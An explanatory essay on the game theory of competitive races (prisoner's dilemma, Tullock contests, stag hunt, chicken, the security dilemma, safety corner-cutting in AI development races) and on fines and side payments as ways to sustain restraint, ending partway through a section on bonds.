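# Can Coordination Stop Competitive Races That Leave Every Racer Worse Off?

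## Why do rivals who each choose well all end up worse off?

A race is a contest in which each rival gains by moving faster or spending more than the others, and all of them bear the resulting harm or risk. States race to build weapons against each other, fishing crews race to catch fish from a shared stock before it runs out, and firms race for a patent that only one of them can hold. In many of these contests, all the rivals would do better if they all held back, but each does better by pressing ahead, taking the others' choices as given. Arms treaties, catch quotas and price cartels are attempts to get all the rivals to hold back.

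Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, provides the tools for studying this problem. A game has players, a set of choices for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of choices. The payoff is a number that is higher the more the player likes the result, after taking into account everything the player spends or risks. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is always the other's loss, so the two have nothing to agree about. Races are not zero-sum, because part of what the rivals spend or risk goes to nobody.

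Measuring the loss takes two benchmarks. One is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. John Nash proposed it in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950), generalising an idea that the economist Cournot had advanced in 1838. An equilibrium is stable, but it need not be good for anybody. The other is the collective optimum, the outcome with the highest total payoff to the racers. The gap between that total and the total at the equilibrium the racers reach on their own is the most that any agreement among them could recover.

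### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard example of such a gap is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), police have arrested two people for robbing a bank and hold them in separate cells. The prosecutor makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both confess than if they both stay silent.

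In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that studied military strategy, had two colleagues play the game a hundred times. They wanted to know whether people would learn to reach Nash's equilibrium, and they seem to have regarded the game as a counterexample to the view that equilibria are the natural solutions of games. Nash objected, in comments that Flood printed in his report, that play over a hundred linked rounds does not show what would be rational in a single round. Albert Tucker, Nash's former graduate adviser, later added the story about prisoners to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. The name "prisoner's dilemma" first appeared in print in a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa.

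In a race the two choices are racing, which means pressing ahead at full effort, and restraint, which means holding back as an agreement would require. Let the payoffs be these, with the first rival's payoff first in each cell:

| | Second rival restrains | Second rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **First rival restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First rival races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists label the four payoffs T for temptation (5, for racing alone), R for reward (3, for mutual restraint), P for punishment (1, for mutual racing) and S for sucker (0, for restraining alone). Any game of this shape with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

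If the second rival shows restraint, the first gets 3 for restraint and 5 for racing. If the second races, the first gets 0 for restraint and 1 for racing. Racing is better for the first rival in both cases, so it doesn't need to predict the second's choice or know the second's payoffs. The same reasoning applies to the second rival, so both race and each gets 1.

Both rivals racing is the only equilibrium. If both hold back, each gets 3, but either could get 5 by racing. If only one races, the other could raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by racing too. If both race, each gets 1, and a rival that stops alone drops to 0, so neither stops.

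Each switch from restraint to racing benefits the rival who makes it but harms the other rival more. Mutual restraint brings the two rivals a total of 6. When one switches to racing, it gains 2 and the other loses 3, so the total falls to 5. When the second rival also switches, it gains 1 and the first loses 4, so the total falls to 2.

Mutual restraint is the best outcome for the pair only if the reward is at least the average of the temptation and sucker payoffs. Here the reward is 3 and that average is 2.5. If the payoff for racing alone were 7 instead of 5, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but the pair would do best by taking turns racing alone, for an average of 3.5 each.

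Otherwise, the argument depends little on the particular numbers. The two rivals' payoffs need not match, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the argument never compares one player's payoff with the other's. (The gap does, because it adds the payoffs together, so they must share a unit such as money.) The players need not be selfish either. Two governments that each pursue what they sincerely believe is good for the world can end up in the bottom right cell if they disagree enough about what that is.

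The dilemma can persist even when only one rival does better by racing no matter what the other does. Suppose the second rival would get only 2 from racing alone, so it would prefer to restrain itself if the first did. The second knows the first's payoffs and expects it to race, so it races too, since it would get 0 from restraining alone and 1 from racing. Some races lack even one rival for whom racing is always better, and in some of those, trust would be enough to hold both sides back.

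### Spending to win: the Tullock contest

In most real races, rivals choose how much to compete, not just whether to. A state decides how many missiles to build, and a firm decides how much to spend on research. The usual model for this is the Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, who worked on rent-seeking, which means spending to capture a prize rather than to produce anything. *The theory of contests*, a 2007 survey by Corchón, applies the same framework to lawsuits, wars, lobbying, patents and bids to host the Olympic Games.

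The set-up is short. There are n rivals and one prize, worth V to each of them. Each rival chooses how much to spend, and its chance of winning equals its share of all the spending. If nobody spends, all have the same chance. The money is gone whether or not the rival wins. Write x for one rival's spending and Y for what all the others spend together. Its expected payoff is then

V · x/(x + Y) − x.

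One more unit of spending costs 1 and raises the chance of winning by Y/(x + Y)². A rival therefore keeps adding until the extra chance is worth exactly what it costs:

V · Y/(x + Y)² = 1.

Corchón proves that with identical rivals there is only one equilibrium and that all of them spend the same amount in it. So Y = (n − 1)x and x + Y = nx. Putting these in gives V(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1, and hence

- spending by each rival: x = (n − 1)V/n²
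- spending by all together: (n − 1)V/n
- expected payoff of each: V/n − (n − 1)V/n² = V/n²

Had nobody spent anything, each rival would still have won with probability 1/n and expected V/n. Equal spending cancels out. Each rival pays only to keep the chance it would have had for nothing. For a prize of 100 the figures are:

| Rivals | Spending by each | Total spending | Net payoff of each | Net payoff of each if none spend |
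|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 10 |

As more rivals join, each spends less, but their total spending grows and approaches the value of the prize. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* attributes to Posner the stronger claim that total spending equals the value of the prize in equilibrium. In the contest described here, that is true only in the limit, as the number of rivals goes to infinity.

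Two rivals competing for a prize of 100 cannot simply stay at zero spending. Each expects 50 there, but if one spends a single unit while the other spends nothing, it wins for certain and nets 99. The best reply to a rival who spends 1 is to spend 9, the best reply to 9 is 21, and the best reply to 21 is just under 25. At 25, each side's spending is the best reply to the other's, so neither has a reason to change. Above that level the best reply falls, to 16 against a rival who spends 64 and to nothing against one who spends 100. In this model, spending therefore settles at a fixed, wasteful level instead of rising endlessly, as people often imagine it does in an arms race.

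Rivals can limit their effort by degrees, and even a partial limit leaves both much better off. If both keep to 10, each nets 40 instead of 25. Stricter limits benefit both sides more, but they also make a breach more tempting. Against a rival who keeps to 10, the best breach is to spend about 22, which nets about 47, or 7 more than complying. Against a rival who keeps to 1, the best breach nets 81, compared with 49 for complying.

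The rivals' total spending also depends on how strongly spending affects the result. In the more general form of the model, each rival's chance of winning is proportional to its spending raised to some power. With a power of one half, two rivals together spend 25 of the 100 instead of 50. With a power of zero, luck alone decides and nobody spends anything. With a high power, slightly outspending a rival greatly improves the chance of winning. For powers above 2, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, find an equilibrium in which the rivals choose their spending at random, because the other side would adjust to any predictable amount.

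### The price of anarchy

Computer scientists measure losses of this kind with a ratio called the price of anarchy. In *Worst-case Equilibria*, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009) used it to measure how much performance a network loses when its users route their own traffic and no authority directs them. They divided the cost of the worst Nash equilibrium by the lowest possible cost. When they first presented the paper in 1999, they called this the coordination ratio.

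Their simplest case has two users, each with one unit of traffic, and two identical links. If each user picks a link by tossing a coin, neither can gain by changing the odds, so this is an equilibrium. Half the time they pick different links and the busier link carries 1 unit. The other half they pick the same link and it carries 2, so the average is 1.5. A traffic controller would put one user on each link and get 1, so the price of anarchy is 1.5. Settling on separate links is also an equilibrium, and a better one, so the definition has to specify the worst equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma and the Tullock contest have one equilibrium each, so there is no need to specify which.

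For payoffs, the ratio is inverted to become the best total payoff divided by the total payoff in equilibrium. For the prisoner's dilemma above, it is 6/2, or 3. In the Tullock contest, the best total is V, since the rivals can divide the chances of winning among themselves and spend nothing. The equilibrium total is n times V/n², or V/n. The ratio is therefore n, which means that ten rivals together keep a tenth of the best total.

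The price of anarchy is a ratio of payoffs, so it can change even when the race does not. If each player in the prisoner's dilemma receives a fixed 10 extra whatever happens, the totals become 26 and 22, and the price of anarchy drops from 3 to about 1.2. The gap between the totals is still 4, which makes it a safer measure of what an agreement could recover.

Both measures also assume that the players reach an equilibrium, and Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, warns that such bounds are meaningful only if the players do. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* cites experiments and surveys on people who spend more in contests than they would in equilibrium, so the formula may well understate the real loss.

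### The racers' optimum and everyone else's

The collective optimum counts only the racers' interests. The two bank robbers would do best together by staying silent, but the public is presumably better off when they don't. Similarly, sellers in a price cartel close their own gap by agreeing not to undercut each other, and their customers pay higher prices. Corchón makes a similar division among contests. A planner who cared about society as a whole would stop many contests that produce nothing useful, such as fights over monopoly rights, but might subsidise a contest in research and development because outsiders benefit from the effort. A race can also harm outsiders, in which case the racers' own gap understates the value of restraint.

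### Binding and self-enforcing agreements

In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) assumed that each player acts independently, without collaboration or communication. Letting the players talk does not by itself change the result. Suppose the two rivals meet and each promises restraint. If the first believes the other's promise, it still expects 5 from racing and 3 from restraint. If it does not, it expects 1 from racing and 0 from restraint. Racing is the better choice either way unless something penalizes breaking the promise.

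Ordinary trade has the same structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bill, who has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, and Rose, who has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each would most like to have both caps, so each does best to keep their own whatever the other does, but both would rather swap than not. People still trade all the time, in part because courts punish those who take the goods and do not deliver. An agreement is binding when an outside authority enforces it with penalties.

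Sovereign states have no court that can reliably compel them, and members of an illegal cartel can hardly sue each other. They must rely on self-enforcing agreements, which each party keeps only because doing so is in its interest, given how the others will respond. In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Telser (1980) says that a party stops if and only if what it gains now by stopping exceeds the expected present value of what it would gain by continuing. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a rival that breaks a pact of restraint gains 2 at once. If the two meet only once, continuing is worth 0, so the rival breaks the pact. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) credit the game theorist Robert Aumann with the insight that equilibria can be viewed as self-enforcing agreements. On that view, a pact of restraint fails in a single round because mutual restraint is not an equilibrium of that round.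 The pact can last only within a larger game in which mutual restraint is an equilibrium.

Rivals can have good reason to join an agreement and still have reason to break it. In the model in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Ray, 2002), one party can commit to the current agreement but must find it worth entering at each date. The other party is free to renege, so the terms have to make reneging unattractive. In the prisoner's dilemma, each rival has reason to join a pact of restraint, which gives each of them 3 when mutual racing would give them 1, but also has reason to break it, because a breach brings 5.

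Conversely, one rival may refuse to sign an agreement even if an outside authority could enforce it perfectly. Suppose two rivals are in a Tullock contest for a prize worth 300 to the first and 100 to the second. In equilibrium, the first spends 56.25, has a three-in-four chance of winning, and expects a net gain of 168.75. The second spends 18.75 and expects a net gain of 6.25. If they instead agreed to ban spending and award the prize by a fair coin toss, the second rival's expected gain would rise to 50, but the first's would fall to 150. Corchón shows that the stronger rival prefers the contest whenever it values the prize more than about 2.4 times as much as the other does. The weaker rival could still pay the stronger one to agree, since it gains 43.75 from the ban while the stronger one loses 18.75, but they would have to agree on the amount.

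## Is every race a prisoner's dilemma?

No. A race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the four payoffs come in the order T > R > P > S, and many races have a different order. If racing alone pays less than mutual restraint, the game is a stag hunt, which game theorists also call an assurance game. If mutual racing is worse for each rival than restraining alone, the game is chicken. An agreement has different work to do in each game:

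| Game | Order of payoffs | Equilibria without random choice | What an agreement must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Both race | Enforcement |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Both restrain, or both race | Assurance that the other will restrain |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | One races and the other restrains | A rule for who yields |

### Stag hunts and chicken

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) retells Rousseau's stag hunt, in which a group of hunters can trap a stag together and all eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, so nobody wants to leave if the rest will stay. A hunter might still leave because he fears that another doesn't understand the situation, can't resist a rabbit, or distrusts somebody else in the group. If he voices this fear, the others have more reason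 to expect him to leave.

Lowering the payoff for racing alone from 5 to 2.5, with the other payoffs unchanged, turns the previous section's prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Each rival now does better by showing restraint if the other does (3 against 2.5), but still does better by racing if the other races (1 against 0). A rival who thinks the other will show restraint with probability q expects 3q from restraint and 2.5q + (1 − q) from racing, so restraint is better only if q is above two thirds.

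So the rivals don't need a court to enforce restraint, but they do need considerable confidence in each other. A promise helps more than it would in a prisoner's dilemma, because a rival who expects restraint in return has reason to keep the promise. But it isn't proof of restraint, because a rival who had already decided to race would make the same promise, since racing alone yields 2.5 and mutual racing only 1.

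The game becomes chicken if the payoff for racing alone goes back to 5 and the payoff for mutual racing falls from 1 to −2, as if mutual racing led to war. Each rival now wants to race if the other will hold back, and to hold back if the other will race. If they have no way to settle who yields, there is an equilibrium in which each races half the time. Both then race in a quarter of all cases, and each expects a payoff of 1.5. If they instead toss a coin and the loser yields, each expects 2.5. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, because the loser would get −2 instead of 0 and the winner would get 3 instead of 5. The coin toss raises their expected total from 3 to 5, but reaching the full 6 from mutual restraint would still take enforcement.

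Without such a rule, each side tries to convince the other that it will not back down. Jervis points out that large shared benefits can encourage this tactic as much as large shared dangers can. De Gaulle got his way in the Common Market by threatening to break it up, because his partners valued it too much to let that happen.

### The security dilemma

Even states that want only to keep what they have can end up in an arms race. This can happen because of what Jervis calls the security dilemma, in which many of the ways a state can make itself safer make other states less safe. Between the world wars, Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open. Any navy that size could also raid other countries' coasts, cut off their trade and isolate their colonies, whatever the British intended.

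Planners can also create a dilemma by leaving out the option of restraint. In a British army memorandum of 1903 that Jervis quotes, W. G. Nicholson considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built and Russia did not, Britain would gain a defensive advantage. If Russia built alone, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, they would spend a good deal of money and end up where they started. Nicholson concluded that Britain should build. He never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, an omission that Jervis says strongly biased the analysis.

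Governments make the dilemma worse when they assume that their own peaceful intentions are obvious. In the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Acheson agreed with Senator Connally that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection was evidence of Soviet aggressiveness. But governments can also be too alert to the dilemma. Jervis thinks that British leaders in the 1930s, who believed that mutual fear had helped cause the First World War, treated Hitler as an insecure defender with limited grievances when he was an aggressor. A state that mistakes a prisoner's dilemma for a stag hunt will offer reassurance that its rival intends to exploit.

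The dilemma is more severe when offence has the advantage, meaning that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. A stronger defence lowers the payoff for racing alone, because the racer can conquer less with its extra weapons, and raises the payoff for restraining alone, because being behind is less dangerous. Suppose the payoff for racing alone falls from 5 to 2.5 and the payoff for restraining alone rises from 0 to 0.5. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, in which restraint is the better choice for a side that is more than 50% confident the other will also restrain itself. If the payoff for restraining alone had stayed at 0, that threshold would be two thirds. If it rises further, to 1.5, restraint is the best choice whatever the other side does, and no agreement is necessary.

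A strong defence also limits the arms race. When one side adds weapons, the other can restore its security with a smaller addition, and the first can respond with a smaller one still, until the build-up levels off. A state that can survive being cheated can also wait for an aggressor to show its intentions before responding. Britain could do this after the Napoleonic Wars because the sea protected it, but Austria could not because it was surrounded by strong powers.

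Jervis adds a second condition, which is whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If they can, a state can arm for its own protection without alarming anyone.

Decision makers act on what they believe about the balance between attack and defence, and they can be wrong. Before 1914, most European leaders had concluded from Bismarck's quick victories that the attacker would win the next war too. Both sides thought that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation, and each knew that the other thought so. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the armies had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches rather than enemy territory. At sea, everyone already knew that mines, submarines and coastal fortifications favoured the defender, and each navy prepared to defend itself at the start of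 the war. This doesn't prove that accurate beliefs would have prevented the war on land, and Jervis allows that it might have broken out anyway.

### When racing risks a disaster

Some races endanger the racers themselves. Suppose that in the original prisoner's dilemma, any racing, by one rival or both, brings a disaster with probability d that reduces every payoff to zero. The expected payoff for racing alone falls from 5 to 5(1 − d), and the expected payoff for mutual racing falls from 1 to 1 − d. The payoff for mutual restraint stays at 3 because nobody has raced. Racing alone is therefore worse than mutual restraint when 5(1 − d) < 3, or when d is above 0.4.

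| Probability of disaster | Racing alone | Both racing, each | Confidence in the other's restraint needed to restrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | No level is enough |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | No level is enough |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.4 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 9% |

The last column comes from comparing the expected payoff of restraint, 3q, with that of racing, (1 − d)(1 + 4q). Restraint has the higher payoff when q is above (1 − d)/(4d − 1).

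A higher risk of disaster makes restraint easier to agree on, but it doesn't rule out a race. If one rival races, the other gets 0 by holding back and 1 − d by racing, where d is the risk of disaster. Racing therefore pays more unless disaster is certain. One racer is enough to create the full risk, so the second rival can't reduce it by holding back. At a risk of 0.8, two rivals who expect each other to race will both do so, for a total payoff of 0.4, instead of the 6 they would get if both held back.

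The risk determines which game the rivals are playing, so a mistake about the risk can keep a race going. Suppose the true risk is 0.6 but the first rival believes it is 0.2. It expects 4 from racing alone and 3 from mutual restraint, so it races. The second rival knows both the true risk and the first rival's belief, so it expects the first to race. It races too, because it expects 0.4 from racing and nothing from restraint.

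Correcting the first rival's mistake may not help. If both know that the risk is 0.6 but each thinks the other believes it is 0.2, both still race, and each takes the other's racing as confirmation. Even a suspicion can be enough to cause a race. At a risk of 0.45, a rival will hold back only if it is at least 69% confident that the other will too, so it will race if it sees a one-in-three chance that the other underestimates the danger. Evidence of the danger therefore works best when both sides have it and each knows that the other accepts it.

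### Cutting corners on safety

Real racers can also choose how much danger to create. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. They note that the same model fits other technologies where finishing first brings a large advantage.

There are n teams. Each has a random capability c between 0 and a ceiling µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

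Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. (This is less odd than it sounds, because a team may know its own resources and still have no idea how hard the problem is.) All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting another team win is worth s − s(1 − e), or se. But if the team would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n on average. The gain and the cost balance when

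s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if µ/(en) is 1 or more. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A higher µ increases it, because capability then matters more than risk-taking.

If every team knows every capability, the leader only has to worry about the runner-up, which trails it in capability by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to s − Δ, which is also its project's chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e), where e is the share of the benefit a team loses when a rival succeeds instead. The two payoffs are equal at s = Δ/e. Above that level the runner-up does better by overtaking, so Δ/e is the safest the leader can be and still win. The leader can therefore be more careful the further ahead it is, and takes almost no precautions when it is barely ahead.

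Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case in which each team knows only its own capability. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Each knows only its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Having fewer teams usually does too, but adding teams can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

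Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own. Knowing the other teams' capabilities as well as one's own usually raises the risk further, although it can lower it when both µ and enmity are low. This complicates efforts to build trust through openness, but Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

The result depends on how decisive a lead is. In Armstrong's model, the slightest advantage guarantees victory, and only the winner's precautions matter. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) relax both assumptions for two rivals in a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are highly decisive. Otherwise public knowledge is often safer, because rivals who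 learn they are far apart compete less, which outweighs the corner-cutting by rivals who learn they are close. They also find that the race is more dangerous when the loser's precautions matter too, partly because each side relies on the other's efforts. The published version, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), retains the two opposing effects of information and the finding that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

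Enmity also has this effect in a model built on different choices. *Safety Not Guaranteed* analyzes when states deploy a technology before learning to make it safe. In its model, a laggard whose rivalry with the leader is only moderate does not use the risky technology unless it catches up.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest several remedies, including merging teams, sharing discoveries and favouring technical approaches in which taking risks gains little. These change the race, so they can reduce the danger even if nobody enforces a promise. The teams could also agree to be safer than they would be in equilibrium, but then each would again have a reason to cheat.

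### The argument over AI

People disagree about whether the race to build advanced AI is a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the race as a contest between two countries, such as the United States and China, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Despite the paper's title, its model yields a prisoner's dilemma only under one condition.

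Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country is certain to build AGI. It receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still gets there first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for the danger of a rushed AGI. The expected payoffs are:

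- both at baseline: (A + B)/2 each
- accelerating alone: (1 − x)A + xB − c
- staying at baseline alone: xA + (1 − x)B − c
- both accelerating: (A + B)/2 − c each

Accelerating alone beats mutual restraint when (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c. The left side is the value of the improved chance of being first. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, that value is 2. If c is 1, the four payoffs in the order above are 6, 7, 3 and 5, which make the race a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, they are 6, 5, 1 and 3, which make it a stag hunt.

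Abraham and colleagues assume that a second accelerating country adds no further danger, and they list this among the assumptions worth changing. Suppose instead that one accelerating country lowers each side's payoff by 1, but two lower it by 4. Each country then gets 6 if both hold back and 2 if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets 7 and the other gets 3. The race would then be a game of chicken rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and the countries would need to settle who holds back.

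They also consider a version in which the countries keep investing until AGI arrives. In each round there is a probability p that it does not arrive, and both earn something from ordinary progress. If both countries commit to a fixed pace, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F,

where C is what a country earns per round when both are at baseline and F is what it earns by accelerating alone. With the numbers for the prisoner's dilemma above, C needs to exceed F by only 0.11 if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, but by 1 if the chance is 50%. A nearer finish makes restraint harder. It is not obvious, though, that the slower country would earn more in the meantime at all.

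A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), begins with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. It finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, even though cooperation would bring the highest economic growth.

An essay of August 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues against this framing. Its author responds in part to Hunter Ash, who had written that mutual restraint could work only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%". In the essay's model, each side either builds superintelligent AI or does not. If neither builds, both get 0. The winner of the race gets W and the loser gets −W, unless the winner loses control of its AI, which happens with probability q and gives both sides a much worse payoff, D. Building alone is then worth (1 − q)W + qD. If both build, each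 has an even chance of winning, so the gains and losses cancel and each expects qD. The race is a prisoner's dilemma while q is below

W/(W + |D|)

and a stag hunt above it. If doom is exactly as bad as winning is good, the threshold is indeed 50%. If doom is nine times as bad, it is 10%, and if doom is 99 times as bad, it is 1%.

The essay and Abraham and colleagues disagree, but not over the algebra. If x is 0 in RAND's model, so that a lone accelerator always wins, and winning is worth W and losing −W, the condition for a prisoner's dilemma becomes W > c. The essay's condition can be rearranged as W > q(W + |D|). The two conditions are the same if c equals q(W + |D|), which is what a lone racer expects to lose by risking disaster.

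They disagree about what happens if both sides hold back. Abraham and colleagues assume that one country will build AGI anyway, only more carefully, and that careful development carries none of the shared danger. The essay's author assumes that nobody builds it and nothing happens. Restraint removes the whole risk if both sides can stop, but only the extra danger from haste if AGI is coming regardless. In that second case, if careful development turned out to be just as dangerous as hasty development, restraint would remove no danger at all. Each country would then do best to accelerate however deadly AGI was, and the two would gain nothing from an agreement to hold back.

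The essay also takes a position on how large the danger is, which Abraham and colleagues leave open. According to the essay, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who both run AI companies, have put the probability of doom at 10% or more. That would pass the threshold if doom is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. This ratio is a judgement, and one reader replied that people who expect AI to save them from ageing and death may value winning far more, which would raise the threshold.

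Ash and Leopold Aschenbrenner also worry about losing the race. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that falling months behind could mean being left behind permanently. The essay's author shows that the loser's payoff doesn't affect the threshold, since nobody loses the race when both sides hold back, but it does affect how much they need to trust each other. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good and has a 20% chance of happening, and losing is as bad as winning is good, each side must be at least 44% confident that the other will hold back before it makes sense to do the same. If losing is three times as bad, each must be at least 62% confident. Ash and Aschenbrenner are therefore right that the stakes make an agreement fragile, even where the game is a stag hunt. Like Abraham and colleagues, the essay's author concludes that the sides would need a way to verify each other's restraint.

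Both models also assume that the two sides estimate the danger equally, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation. Suppose doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and one government puts the probability of doom at 5% while the other puts it at 20%. The first is below the 10% threshold, so it builds regardless of what the second does. The second would hold back if the first did, but it expects the first to build, so it builds too.

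## Can contracts and commitment devices turn a race into cooperation?

Contracts and commitment devices can turn a race into cooperation if a rival loses more than it gains by breaking a promise. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a rival gains 2 by racing while the other holds back (5 instead of 3). A court or regulator can cancel that gain with a fine. Rivals who answer to no court can pay each other, share the prize or restrict their own ability to race, but someone must enforce any payments, and the other side must be able to see any restrictions.

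### Fines

Suppose an outside authority fines each rival F for racing. The payoff from racing alone falls to 5 − F and from mutual racing to 1 − F, while the payoffs for restraint stay at 3 and 0. Restraint is better against a restrained rival if F is above 2, and against a racing rival if F is above 1. Any fine above 2 therefore makes restraint the best choice whatever the other rival does, so neither races or has to pay the fine.

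A fine between 1 and 2 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game of chicken. With a fine of 1.5, a player who races alone gets 3.5, but if both race, each loses 0.5.

If the authority catches only a fraction q of breaches, a rival that goes by the average result expects to lose qF, and the condition becomes qF > 2. A larger fine lets the authority inspect less often and so spend less, but a racer can't pay more than it has. If a racer can lose at most 10, the authority must catch more than one breach in five.

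In the Tullock contest, where rivals choose how much to spend, a tax can reduce spending as a fine would. When two rivals compete for a prize of 100, each spends 25. A tax of 1 on every unit spent cuts each rival's spending to 12.5. But each also pays 12.5 in tax, so the rivals are no better off unless they get the tax back. If each receives the tax the other paid, each nets 37.5 on average instead of 25.

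### Paying a rival to hold back

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that people whose actions affect each other can bargain their way to an efficient result if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing. The prisoner's dilemma seems to suit his argument. When both rivals are holding back, one that switches to racing gains 2 and the other loses 3, so a payment for restraint can leave both better off. Suppose each promises the other 2.5 for holding back. If both hold back, the payments cancel and each gets 3. If one races alone, it pays 2.5 and receives nothing, so both end up with 2.5. If both race, each gets 1. Each rival now does better by holding back, whatever the other does.

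Would the rivals choose to make these promises? Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, study a game in which players first announce binding payments and then choose their actions. One of their examples is the prisoner's dilemma used here with 1 subtracted from every payoff, which doesn't affect the reasoning. Suppose the second rival promises the first 2 for holding back. The first could make the same promise in return and get 3. But it can do better by promising the second 1.1 for each rival that holds back, itself included. The payoffs become:

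| | Second rival restrains | Second rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **First rival restrains** | 2.8, 3.2 | 0.9, 4.1 |
| **First rival races** | 3.9, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

By offering to pay for its own restraint, the first rival offsets part of the second's offer and so assures the second that the first will race. The second can then get 1.1 by holding back or 1 by racing, so it holds back. The first gets 3.9, for a combined 5, less than the 6 they would get together if both held back.

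Either rival can secure almost 4 by racing and paying the other just over 1 to hold back. A stable deal would therefore have to give each at least 4, or 8 in total, but there is only 6 to share. Jackson and Wilkie show that the only equilibria are inefficient and have the rivals choosing their offers at random. If the payoff from racing alone were 4 instead of 5, each could secure only 3, the same as under mutual restraint, and side payments would work. Both games are prisoner's dilemmas, so whether rivals can buy each other's restraint depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order.

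Coase's argument works better when only one party harms the other. If a steel mill affects a laundry but the laundry doesn't affect the mill, the laundry can pay the mill to cut its output to the efficient level, and neither gains by distorting the deal. In a race, the competitors harm each other. Jackson and Wilkie find that side payments generally fail to protect a shared resource, because each user wants to pay the others to take little while taking a lot itself. They also find that two firms can use side payments to sustain a monopoly price if they compete on price, but not if they compete on quantity.

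One remedy is a contract that bars its parties from making further contracts with each other. Another may be to have the rivals take turns making offers. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that alternating offers allow more of a certain type of efficiency than simultaneous ones, although Jackson and Wilkie think the timing of offers makes little difference.

### Bonds and hostages

Side payments are much more effective among three rivals than between two. Suppose one rival promises to pay each of the others a large sum M if it races. If there is only one other rival, the recipient can cancel the commitment by promising to return M. If there are two, either recipient would have to return 2M to cancel it, after receiving only M.

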